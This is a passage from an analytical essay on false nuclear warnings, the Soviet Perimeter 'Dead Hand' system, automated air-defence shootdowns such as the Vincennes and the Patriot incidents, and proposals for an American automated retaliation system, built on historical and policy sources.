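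The next day Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He said he had contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that together they had followed the rocket's whole flight.

### How close Russia came to a launch in 1995

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that "we believe" senior officers told Yeltsin that he had to launch. The Russian accounts that Russia Matters quotes do not mention this, though one says that the president was offered the option of retaliating and did not hurry.

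Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian defence ministry, said there was no danger, "none at all". According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert".

Podvig has become more sceptical over time. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), he wrote that Russian authorities had never officially disclosed the details, but the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020 he told Russia Matters that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, though it probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army. He found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day, and he rated the danger at perhaps three out of ten.

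Several people had a motive to dramatise the event. The newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was damaging its military reputation. *Izvestia*'s sources said that the warning forces wanted to prove their worth because the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take them over. Dvorkin had an institutional reason to play the danger down. These motives do not show that the briefcase scene was staged, and it is still unclear whether Yeltsin learned of the rocket while it was in flight.

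A launch was unlikely, whichever account is correct. Yeltsin described consulting and watching, and according to Sokov the alert ended before it reached the missile crews. Podvig adds that the Russian system was not designed to fire in response to a single missile, and that standard procedure was to wait for explosions on Russian territory.

### Which faults a machine rule could have caught

*Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (Podvig, 2006) distinguishes an accidental launch caused by a false alarm from one caused by misreading what the warning system reports. In 1983 the satellites reported launches that had not occurred, whereas in 1995 the radars correctly detected a large rocket whose purpose was unclear.

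Suppose a machine could have ordered a strike based on the data available during each incident, and that one reported missile was enough unless a further rule prevented it. The table shows how some simple rules would probably have performed, and the drawback of each in a real attack.

| Rule | 1983 | 1995 | Cost in a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out sunlight reflected from clouds | Holds | Fires | Might hide a real plume in the same line of sight |
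| Ignore launches notified in advance | Fires | Holds if the notice reaches the machine | An attacker could send a false notice |
| Require more than five missiles | Holds | Holds | Misses a small attack or a single blinding explosion |
| Require satellites and radars to agree | Holds | Holds | Misses submarine missiles, which Oko could not see |
| Require a radar track towards home territory | Holds | Holds once the course is clear | Uses up about half the warning time for land-based missiles |
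| Wait for nuclear explosions | Holds | Holds | Loses the missiles destroyed in their silos |

Engineers changed the hardware and software to reject reflected sunlight only after the false alarm had revealed the problem. They could have programmed a minimum number of missiles beforehand, because Soviet planners already expected any attack to be massive. Chatham House accepts that programmers could have included the number of missiles, but doubts that they can foresee every situation. A machine could therefore have applied Petrov's best-known argument, that a real attack would involve more missiles. His suspicion of the reliability rating would have been harder to program, because it came from knowing how the system behaved when it was working properly.

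The 1995 error would in some ways have been easier for a machine to avoid. The radar data were sound, and a program that waited for a longer track could have worked out that the rocket was not approaching Russia. Checking launch notices would have been less dependable, because the notice did not get from the authorities who received it to the operators, and it might not have reached a computer either.

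A fire at the control centre in May 2001 left Russia with no satellite warning for almost four months. During that time, a machine that required satellites and radars to agree could not have responded to any attack. If its designers had let it rely on one type of sensor during an outage, they would have exposed it to a false alarm like that of 1983. A RAND scenario describes a depleted Russian constellation in which the only satellite in position detects flares near American missile fields. It cannot immediately distinguish launches from fires at oil or gas facilities, or from sunlight on high clouds.

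## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitating strike

If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders in 1983 would have waited to launch until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. That plan required someone with authority to survive the explosions and still be able to send a launch order to the missiles. An enemy could defeat it with a decapitating strike, which aims the first warheads at the leaders and their communications. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, so that its surviving missiles could still receive a launch order after such a strike.

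Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start of Perimeter's development to 1974. The essay draws heavily on *The Dead Hand*, David Hoffman's history of the arms race. At the time, a command system called Signal passed launch orders to missile crews, who had to carry them out. In exercises, many officers telephoned headquarters to check that the order was genuine. Planners had reason to dislike this, because after a decapitating strike there might be nobody to answer. But the calls also guarded against mistaken orders, and Perimeter would bypass that check.

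The fear of decapitation grew in the early 1980s. The United States was deploying Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that one could destroy Moscow six minutes after launch. The leaders were also old and ill. Konstantin Chernenko, who took over in 1984, was in hospital for most of his time in office.

### From the General Staff to the command rockets

The American public learned of the system in October 1993 from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an article in the New York Times. Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed important details. His account centres on a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. The first missile carried a launch order to the second, though the launches looked like an ordinary exercise.

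The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, first armed the system by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes that normally prevent lower-ranking officers from launching missiles without permission. With these, the station could assemble a valid launch order without further help. It had devices to detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff.

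The station sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test range. The rocket, which carried a radio transmitter, took off automatically, flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. A large SS-18 missile then left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

In a war, the station would have used a buried low-frequency antenna to signal command rockets up to 600 miles away. During a flight of about half an hour, the rockets would have passed over all the Soviet missile fields and launched the missiles there without any action by local crews. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*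 (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded collection of interviews.

The test showed that a rocket could relay a launch order and that a missile would launch on receiving it. The test presumably did not include a nuclear explosion, so it provided no evidence that the sensors could recognise an attack.

The central command could also launch the command rockets directly, without the sensors, if it detected an attack and had no time for the normal procedure, according to Rijmenants's (2010) summary of an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with strategic weapons. The same rockets could therefore serve launch on warning as well as retaliation after impact. This may explain some contradictions in former officials' accounts of "the system", since they do not always make clear whether they mean the rockets or the automatic trigger.

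The United States had addressed the same problem with less equipment and more predelegation. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, told Schneider that the Russians automated because they did not trust their people to use the weapons. The telephone calls during exercises fit his explanation.

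### The conditions for a launch

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) gives the fullest public description of Perimeter's logic. Thompson, a journalist, relied mainly on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped make the system work. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes much of the sequence. All four conditions in the table must be true for a launch.

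| Condition | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Leaders have armed the system | Nothing, whatever the sensors register |
| Sensors indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil | The system keeps monitoring |
| The links to the General Staff are dead | The system waits, then shuts down if 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack |
| The crew in the bunker decides to launch | The command rockets stay where they are |

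The third condition exists because a working link suggests that senior officers are alive and can order retaliation themselves. If the link is dead, authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker. Thompson writes that that person could be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

In this version, the machine's finding leaves the launch to people, but to far fewer of them than in the normal Russian chain. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* counts almost 6,000 officers on duty at the combat posts of the missile forces. Perimeter, according to Hoffman, has three officers in a spherical bunker.

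The sequence includes a waiting period only if the links survive. If they fail, Thompson says, authority passes "immediately". A break that engineers could repair in ten minutes might therefore be long enough to lead to a launch, unless the crew chose to wait.

### Whether the crew could refuse

Blair wrote that a small crew had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Korobushin went further, saying in December 1992 that the system would launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

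Hoffman describes a partly automatic system in which the duty officers decide. In an obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today, he writes that Yarynich was assigned to perfect the system in 1984, visited its bunkers, saw it go on combat duty in 1985, and cautiously gave Blair key details about it in the early 1990s. Blair and Hoffman were therefore relying partly on the same man, so their disagreement is less a conflict between witnesses than it seems. The team that Blair describes as carrying out mechanical procedures may well be the crew that Hoffman describes as making the decision. By 2007 Blair himself was calling the system semi-automatic.

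Other testimony suggests that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic trigger and rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his staff had designed one that used seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved the concept. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who later told the Americans that an automatic system existed, and the trigger "was never realized".

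General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on doctrine, also said the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contrasts his account with those of several other interviewees, who said the automatic trigger was deployed but would be switched on only in a crisis.

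Perimeter seems most likely to have been deployed with a crew that could refuse to launch. Yarynich had worked on the system that entered service, whereas Surikov and Danilevich described a design that did not. Korobushin may have meant only that nobody at the missile silos had to push a button, which is consistent with a crew elsewhere making the decision. However, all of these accounts are from memory, and the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based on notes.

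It is unclear how much protection the crew provided. According to Beudot, Yarynich called them a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might ask what the point of launching was if half the world was already gone. An officer who reasoned this way would refuse to launch even if he believed the attack was real, so he would also stop a mistaken launch that he had failed to recognise.

Yet Hoffman thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button if the conditions on their checklist were met. Their sensors would be detecting explosions, and they would have reason to think everyone they knew was dead. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

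### A false alarm in peacetime

Perimeter would not have fired if Petrov's false alarm of September 1983 had occurred a few years later, with the system in service. The satellites would have reported five missiles from Montana, but Perimeter would have been off, its sensors would have detected no explosion, and the General Staff would still have been reachable by telephone. Any one of these last three conditions would have been enough to prevent it from firing.

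A leader could still arm Perimeter in response to the false alarm. Its sensors would have nothing to detect, and after half an hour without an impact the leader could switch it off. Perimeter would launch only if something else went wrong during that half hour. The greater danger from the satellites' mistake would be that leaders could still choose to launch on warning through the ordinary chain of command.

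A fault in Perimeter's own sensors would matter more, and protection against one seems to have depended heavily on keeping the system switched off outside a crisis. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system accidentally, he answered that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis, without claiming that the sensors could tell an earthquake from a bomb.

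### A misread explosion in a crisis

Suppose Soviet and American forces are fighting in Europe without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leadership has armed Perimeter. A bomb sets off a large ammunition store near the radio station, and the explosion cuts the cables to the General Staff.

Whether the system would mistake an exploding ammunition store for a nuclear attack depends on how many kinds of evidence it requires. The explosion would produce a flash, a ground shock and a rise in air pressure, but no radioactivity. Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the system. If it requires all three, the explosion would not trigger it. Rijmenants lists a flash, seismic shock, radiation or atmospheric density, which suggests that one might be enough, in which case the explosion could trigger it. A strike on a nuclear power station or a weapons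 depot would be harder to distinguish from a nuclear attack under either rule, because it could also scatter radioactive material.

The same explosion would also have broken the link. One bomb could therefore satisfy both conditions, a common-cause failure in what look like separate safeguards. A conventional attack on command posts would be especially likely to satisfy both, since its purpose would be to cut communications.

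If the last step was automatic, the command rockets would now launch. If a crew controlled it, the outcome would depend on what its three officers could find out. They might notice that only one explosion had occurred, whereas a real attempt to destroy the leadership would probably involve many, or they might reach another command post by radio. But their procedure is based on the assumption that silence from Moscow means the city has been destroyed, and they might think that every minute spent checking put the command rockets at greater risk.

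The need to arm the system would not have prevented this accident, because leaders arm it when broken links and large explosions are most likely. Blair likewise wrote in 1993 that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it "clearly increases in a nuclear crisis".

"Only in a crisis" might also cover a long time. Kataev, who joined in Korobushin's interview, said that his department had considered the early 1980s "a crisis period, a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Perimeter was not yet in service for most of those years, but if officials had applied the same standard later, they might have left the system armed for months.

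### Arming the system and waiting

Some of those who knew the system best believed it made a mistaken war less likely. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter took the whole responsibility off individual politicians and officers. Yarynich and another Russian source, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise launch too early in a crisis, according to a passage of Thompson's article in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*.

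The argument is that, without Perimeter, a leader who cannot tell whether a warning is true can either fire at once, perhaps because of a false alarm, or wait and risk being killed before he can order retaliation. Perimeter lets him arm the system and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and he switches the system off. If it is true, retaliation can follow even if he has been killed. Thompson adds that explosions on home territory are much easier to confirm than launches thousands of miles away.

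Korobushin said that the Soviets regarded an attack as confirmed only when radar had established the trajectories, about 14 minutes before impact, and that an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. A leader who wanted to fire before impact therefore had to decide within those 14 minutes, while one who trusted Perimeter to retaliate afterward did not.

This reasoning holds for a leader who would launch quickly because he expects to be killed, but it applies much less to one who fears losing the missiles, since Perimeter can fire only those that survive the attack. Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could ride out an attack and respond effectively, "if at all". He said they therefore preferred to strike first if they thought an attack was coming, and considered launch on warning a less attractive alternative.

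Korobushin's account is also some evidence against the argument. He said the missile forces had built their control system to fire as soon as they detected launches, and had prepared only for that kind of retaliation. Beudot lists the move away from launch on warning as a benefit of Perimeter, but also writes that launch on warning is still a primary strategy of both countries. At least, the Soviet military kept the ability to launch on warning after it acquired Perimeter.

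If leaders planned to wait for explosions anyway, as Podvig believes, Perimeter made that plan more sensible from 1985 by helping to ensure that an order could still get through afterwards. But it also meant there was less rashness for Perimeter to prevent. The system probably relieved some of the pressure to fire early, perhaps most of all for a leader worried about a strike on Moscow. No leader is publicly known to have armed it and waited, so this benefit is still debatable.

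The argument is strongest when the leader arms Perimeter briefly in response to one doubtful warning. He exposes the country to the system's own faults for perhaps half an hour, but has less reason to launch on a false alarm. If he leaves it armed throughout a conventional war, the exposure lasts for weeks, although he needs the reassurance only during the few minutes when a warning is on the screen. He could avoid most of that exposure by arming it only when a warning arrives, but an attack that gave no warning might kill him before he could arm it.

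### A deterrent that nobody knew about

An enemy who believes that killing the leadership will prevent retaliation has a reason to try it. Perimeter could have removed that reason, but only if the enemy knew about it. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity". The Soviet military did not even tell its own diplomats. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a leading arms negotiator when the system was created, said he had never heard of it, in a passage reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, who had headed the CIA in the 1990s, told Thompson he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that".

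Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), gives two reasons for the secrecy. Soviet officials worried that the United States might disable the system if it found out about it, and they had also built the system to deter themselves. The second reason answers part of Yarynich's complaint. Secrecy prevented Perimeter from deterring an enemy, but the system could still restrain Soviet leaders, who could arm it and wait even if no American had heard of it.

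Secrecy also created a risk that Thompson's reasons do not address. In a conventional war, an American commander who did not know about Perimeter might consider bombing a Soviet command post a limited step. He would not realise that broken communication links and a large explosion were two of the conditions for a nuclear launch.

### Perimeter today

Russia appears to have kept the system. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert, and in 2011 the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that it was operational. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin wanted his officials to keep improving nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. The article also mentions Perimeter, but Putin does not name it in the quoted remarks.

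Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark was a threat and is not evidence of the system's condition.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 892 warheads on land-based missiles, roughly half of its deployed strategic warheads. If Perimeter still works as Blair described, these are the warheads its command rockets could release, minus any that an attack had destroyed. Yarynich told Thompson that engineers were continually upgrading the system, and that he was no longer sure whether the crew would use a button, a key or some other switch. Russia has not disclosed whether the upgrades have changed what the crew is allowed to decide.

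## Air-defence shootdowns in 1988 and 2003

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. Air defence is the closest field in which mistakes have led crews to fire. Its crews fire at aircraft and missiles based on radar and computer data, often within a minute or so. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces shot down two friendly aircraft with the Patriot missile system.

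In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, most recently for the US Army, describes the origin of its automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Hawley thinks such heavy automation suited Safeguard, which would have intercepted the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

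Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. When the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which flew too fast for people to manage every step. The Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 but says this had no effect.

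### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings.

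The computer recognised hostile missiles partly by how they flew. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so the criteria were broad enough for a descending jet to meet. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The missile battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and little information to check. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which automatically answers a radio challenge. The Tornado's transponder did not answer because of a fault, probably in its power supply, and the airmen got no cockpit warning. The missile battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

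The missing reply gave the crew no new evidence that the track was a missile, because the computer had already counted it as a reason for that classification. A picture of the surrounding air traffic would have been separate evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board considered that such a picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

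The crew could also have waited, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The British summary does not give the battery's operating mode, though it describes the crew as making the decision to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and that nobody faced discipline.

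### The American F/A-18

Commanders now wanted a further check before any shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This resembled the arming of Perimeter, where an automatic system also needed one human order before it could launch.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed target and detected an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,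 was killed.

Hawley does not say how long the director had, but he notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask a higher headquarters for permission. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so, which Hawley considers hindsight.

The official account is shorter and somewhat different. The military took more than 20 months to release it (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers violated launch procedures. Hawley doubts the crew that fired ever knew they had hit an aircraft. If he is right, nobody was aiming at White, and a working transponder might not have saved him.

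Other crews saw false missiles. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" while the staff were staring at their screens.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, blamed the losses partly on the use of a largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they make up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. When real targets are this rare, a system that almost never misjudges a friendly aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

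### Iran Air 655

The radar data on the Vincennes were sound. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The following sequence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared the crew's testimony with the tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

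| Minutes after take-off, roughly | Distance from the ship | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 nautical miles | Aegis detects the aircraft |
| 3 | 40 | An operator receives a military IFF code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 4 | 28 | Captain William Rogers tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 5 | 20 | It has answered no warnings, but Rogers holds fire |
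| 6–7 | 15 to 9 | A petty officer reports that it is descending, and Rogers orders the launch |
| 7 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people on board |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The operator had left his equipment set to the area around the airfield instead of moving it to follow the airliner. After that single code, Aegis received only the airliner's ordinary transponder signal, but the air-defence team was already convinced it was tracking an F-14.

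The tapes show that the airliner climbed continuously. The crew gave Rogers the correct altitude for most of the flight, but 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the petty officer began to report a descent, though his own readout would have shown a climb. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at his console, which would also have shown a climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers was watching the gunboats on large displays that could not show altitude.

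Navy medical specialists who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress expects an attack and rejects data that do not fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) attributes part of the mistake to Aegis. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The renumbering explains that answer well, but it explains the petty officer's repeated reports less well, unless he was also following the wrong track.

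Senior officers disagreed about how much the reported altitude affected the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching in silence from a military airfield and could have attacked from its true height. Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles when the ship had detected no electronic emissions from a fighter, so he was open to evidence against an attack.

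Two nearby frigates had better information than Rogers. Both tracked the aircraft as level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. Commander David Carlson of the Sides concluded it was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave Rogers better information.

### How people removed error and how they added it

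The Tornado's crew died because a computer made a mistake and the soldiers relying on it had a minute to decide, almost no independent evidence, and training to trust the computer. On the Vincennes, people introduced the false report that the aircraft was descending, or at least failed to notice the correct altitude on their own screens. The report became more convincing as it moved up the chain of command, because a petty officer's belief reached the captain as the assessment of an experienced officer who had not checked it.

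The same can happen in a nuclear chain, where a president hears about an attack from advisers who heard about it from warning officers. More people in the chain help only if some of them look at separate evidence, as the American command posts did in June 1980. After Flight 655 was shot down, false information reached the top of the American military. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes. The inquiry later contradicted both claims.

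Aegis supplied the aircraft's height, speed and transponder signals but left the crew of the Vincennes to identify it, so they did not overrule a machine that had recognised an airliner. Whether full automation would have saved the passengers depends on the rule for firing. A system programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles and ignored warnings would have shot the airliner down about two minutes earlier than Rogers did. If the rule had also required a descent or emissions from a fighter's radar, the system would have held fire.

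The F/A-18 shootdown is a mixed case. A machine generated the false missile track, and the standby rule gave a person the chance to prevent the launch, but only if that person knew that ordering the launchers to "ready" would make them fire.

### What changed afterwards

Crowe recommended that the Navy look at ways to show on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He wanted senior officers in the control room to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. Crist proposed testing crews under realistic stress. He also issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

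British commanders called for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and for a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, went further and barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission does. Iraq fired no more of them. The restriction reduced the risk of a mistaken shot but increased the risk that Patriot would not fire when needed. Designers of nuclear command systems face the same trade-off between negative and positive control. Similar limits on Patriot were still in force in 2017.

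The Army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened the training much, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automatic in practice. He is also sceptical of human supervision in general, because people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds.

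The Navy repeated the error in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier group against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The ship shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had failed and the sailors on watch did not know it. Investigators nevertheless judged that the captain had enough other information to see that firing was wrong. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

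### How far the comparison reaches

A nuclear warning usually allows more time than these crews had. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and Crist judged that Rogers really had less than that to decide. The American officers who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and used them to call other command posts. A nuclear chain would therefore probably fail less often than the air-defence cases suggest, at least when the supposed missiles come from another continent. A warning of attack by submarines close to the coast would leave about as little time as these crews had.

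A Patriot crew that fires at a real missile may destroy it and survive, but nuclear retaliation does not stop warheads already on their way. A leader whose submarines are safe at sea therefore loses much less by waiting than a crew under attack does. A leader who fears losing his silos or his own life is in a position closer to the crew's.

Air-defence crews also make far more decisions than nuclear forces do, and each mistake does limited damage. Investigators therefore have tapes, wreckage and living witnesses, and the military can try a repair and find out whether it works. The standby rule for Patriot launchers had been in force for less than two weeks when it contributed to a second mistaken shootdown, and the Air Force then replaced it. If a state adopted a similarly flawed procedure for arming an automated nuclear system, only exercises could reveal the flaw before a real crisis.

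## The proposal for an American dead hand and the test of automated threats

Warning systems and air-defence crews have been wrong often enough that a state would need a strong reason to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Supporters have offered two. A machine could retaliate when the leaders were dead or had no time to decide, which was the purpose of Perimeter. It could also make a threat more credible when nobody would expect a human leader to carry it out.

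### A threat that its maker cannot withdraw

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a doomsday machine able to destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought the machine would be a terrifying deterrent, but he rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people and nobody would be able to intervene.

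The economist Thomas Schelling explained why a state might still want to give up some control. If two states can destroy each other, neither gains by carrying out a nuclear threat, so neither has much reason to believe the other's. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, retell his comparison with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must either swerve or crash. Similarly, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer no longer has to convince anyone that he would carry out the threat, because the program launches when its conditions are met, however disastrous the result.

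Such a threat can work even if it isn't certain to be carried out, which is why Schelling wrote of a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 1 by intervening in a war and lose 100 in a nuclear strike. If intervening raises the chance of a strike by one percentage point, the expected loss (1/100 × 100) already cancels the gain.

Automation probably adds little credibility to a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the homeland, because most enemies already expect retaliation. It could add much more when a leader threatens nuclear war over a smaller matter, such as another country's intervention in a conventional war. The best-known American proposal concerns retaliation for a nuclear attack, and is motivated by the fear that the United States might be unable to respond in time, even if its leaders wanted to.

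### The argument from shrinking time

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, made this case in the online magazine War on the Rocks. Both had long experience of American nuclear policy. Their argument has five steps:

1. Deterrence depends on enemies believing that the United States will detect an attack, decide on a response and get the order to its forces.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons are reducing the time available to do this.
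3. The existing command system may therefore be too slow, and an attack may leave it damaged and its users confused.
4. The other ways out have serious drawbacks.
5. The president could therefore choose responses in advance and leave AI to detect an attack, pick the matching response and order it.

Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, and even a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might hit six minutes after launch. They also list stealthy cruise missiles, a Russian nuclear torpedo and a glide vehicle that can manoeuvre in flight.

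They considered three alternatives to an automated system. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing an attack, or station missiles near its enemies' borders so that they would face the same time pressure and would agree to arms control. They were less committed to the automated system than their title suggests. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that it might ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that choosing among the options was not their main concern.

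The proposed American system borrows Perimeter's nickname, "dead hand", but unlike Perimeter it would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming attack. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. That would make it a direct trigger for launch on warning, the arrangement most exposed to false alarms like the one in November 1979.

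### Whether the new weapons leave less time

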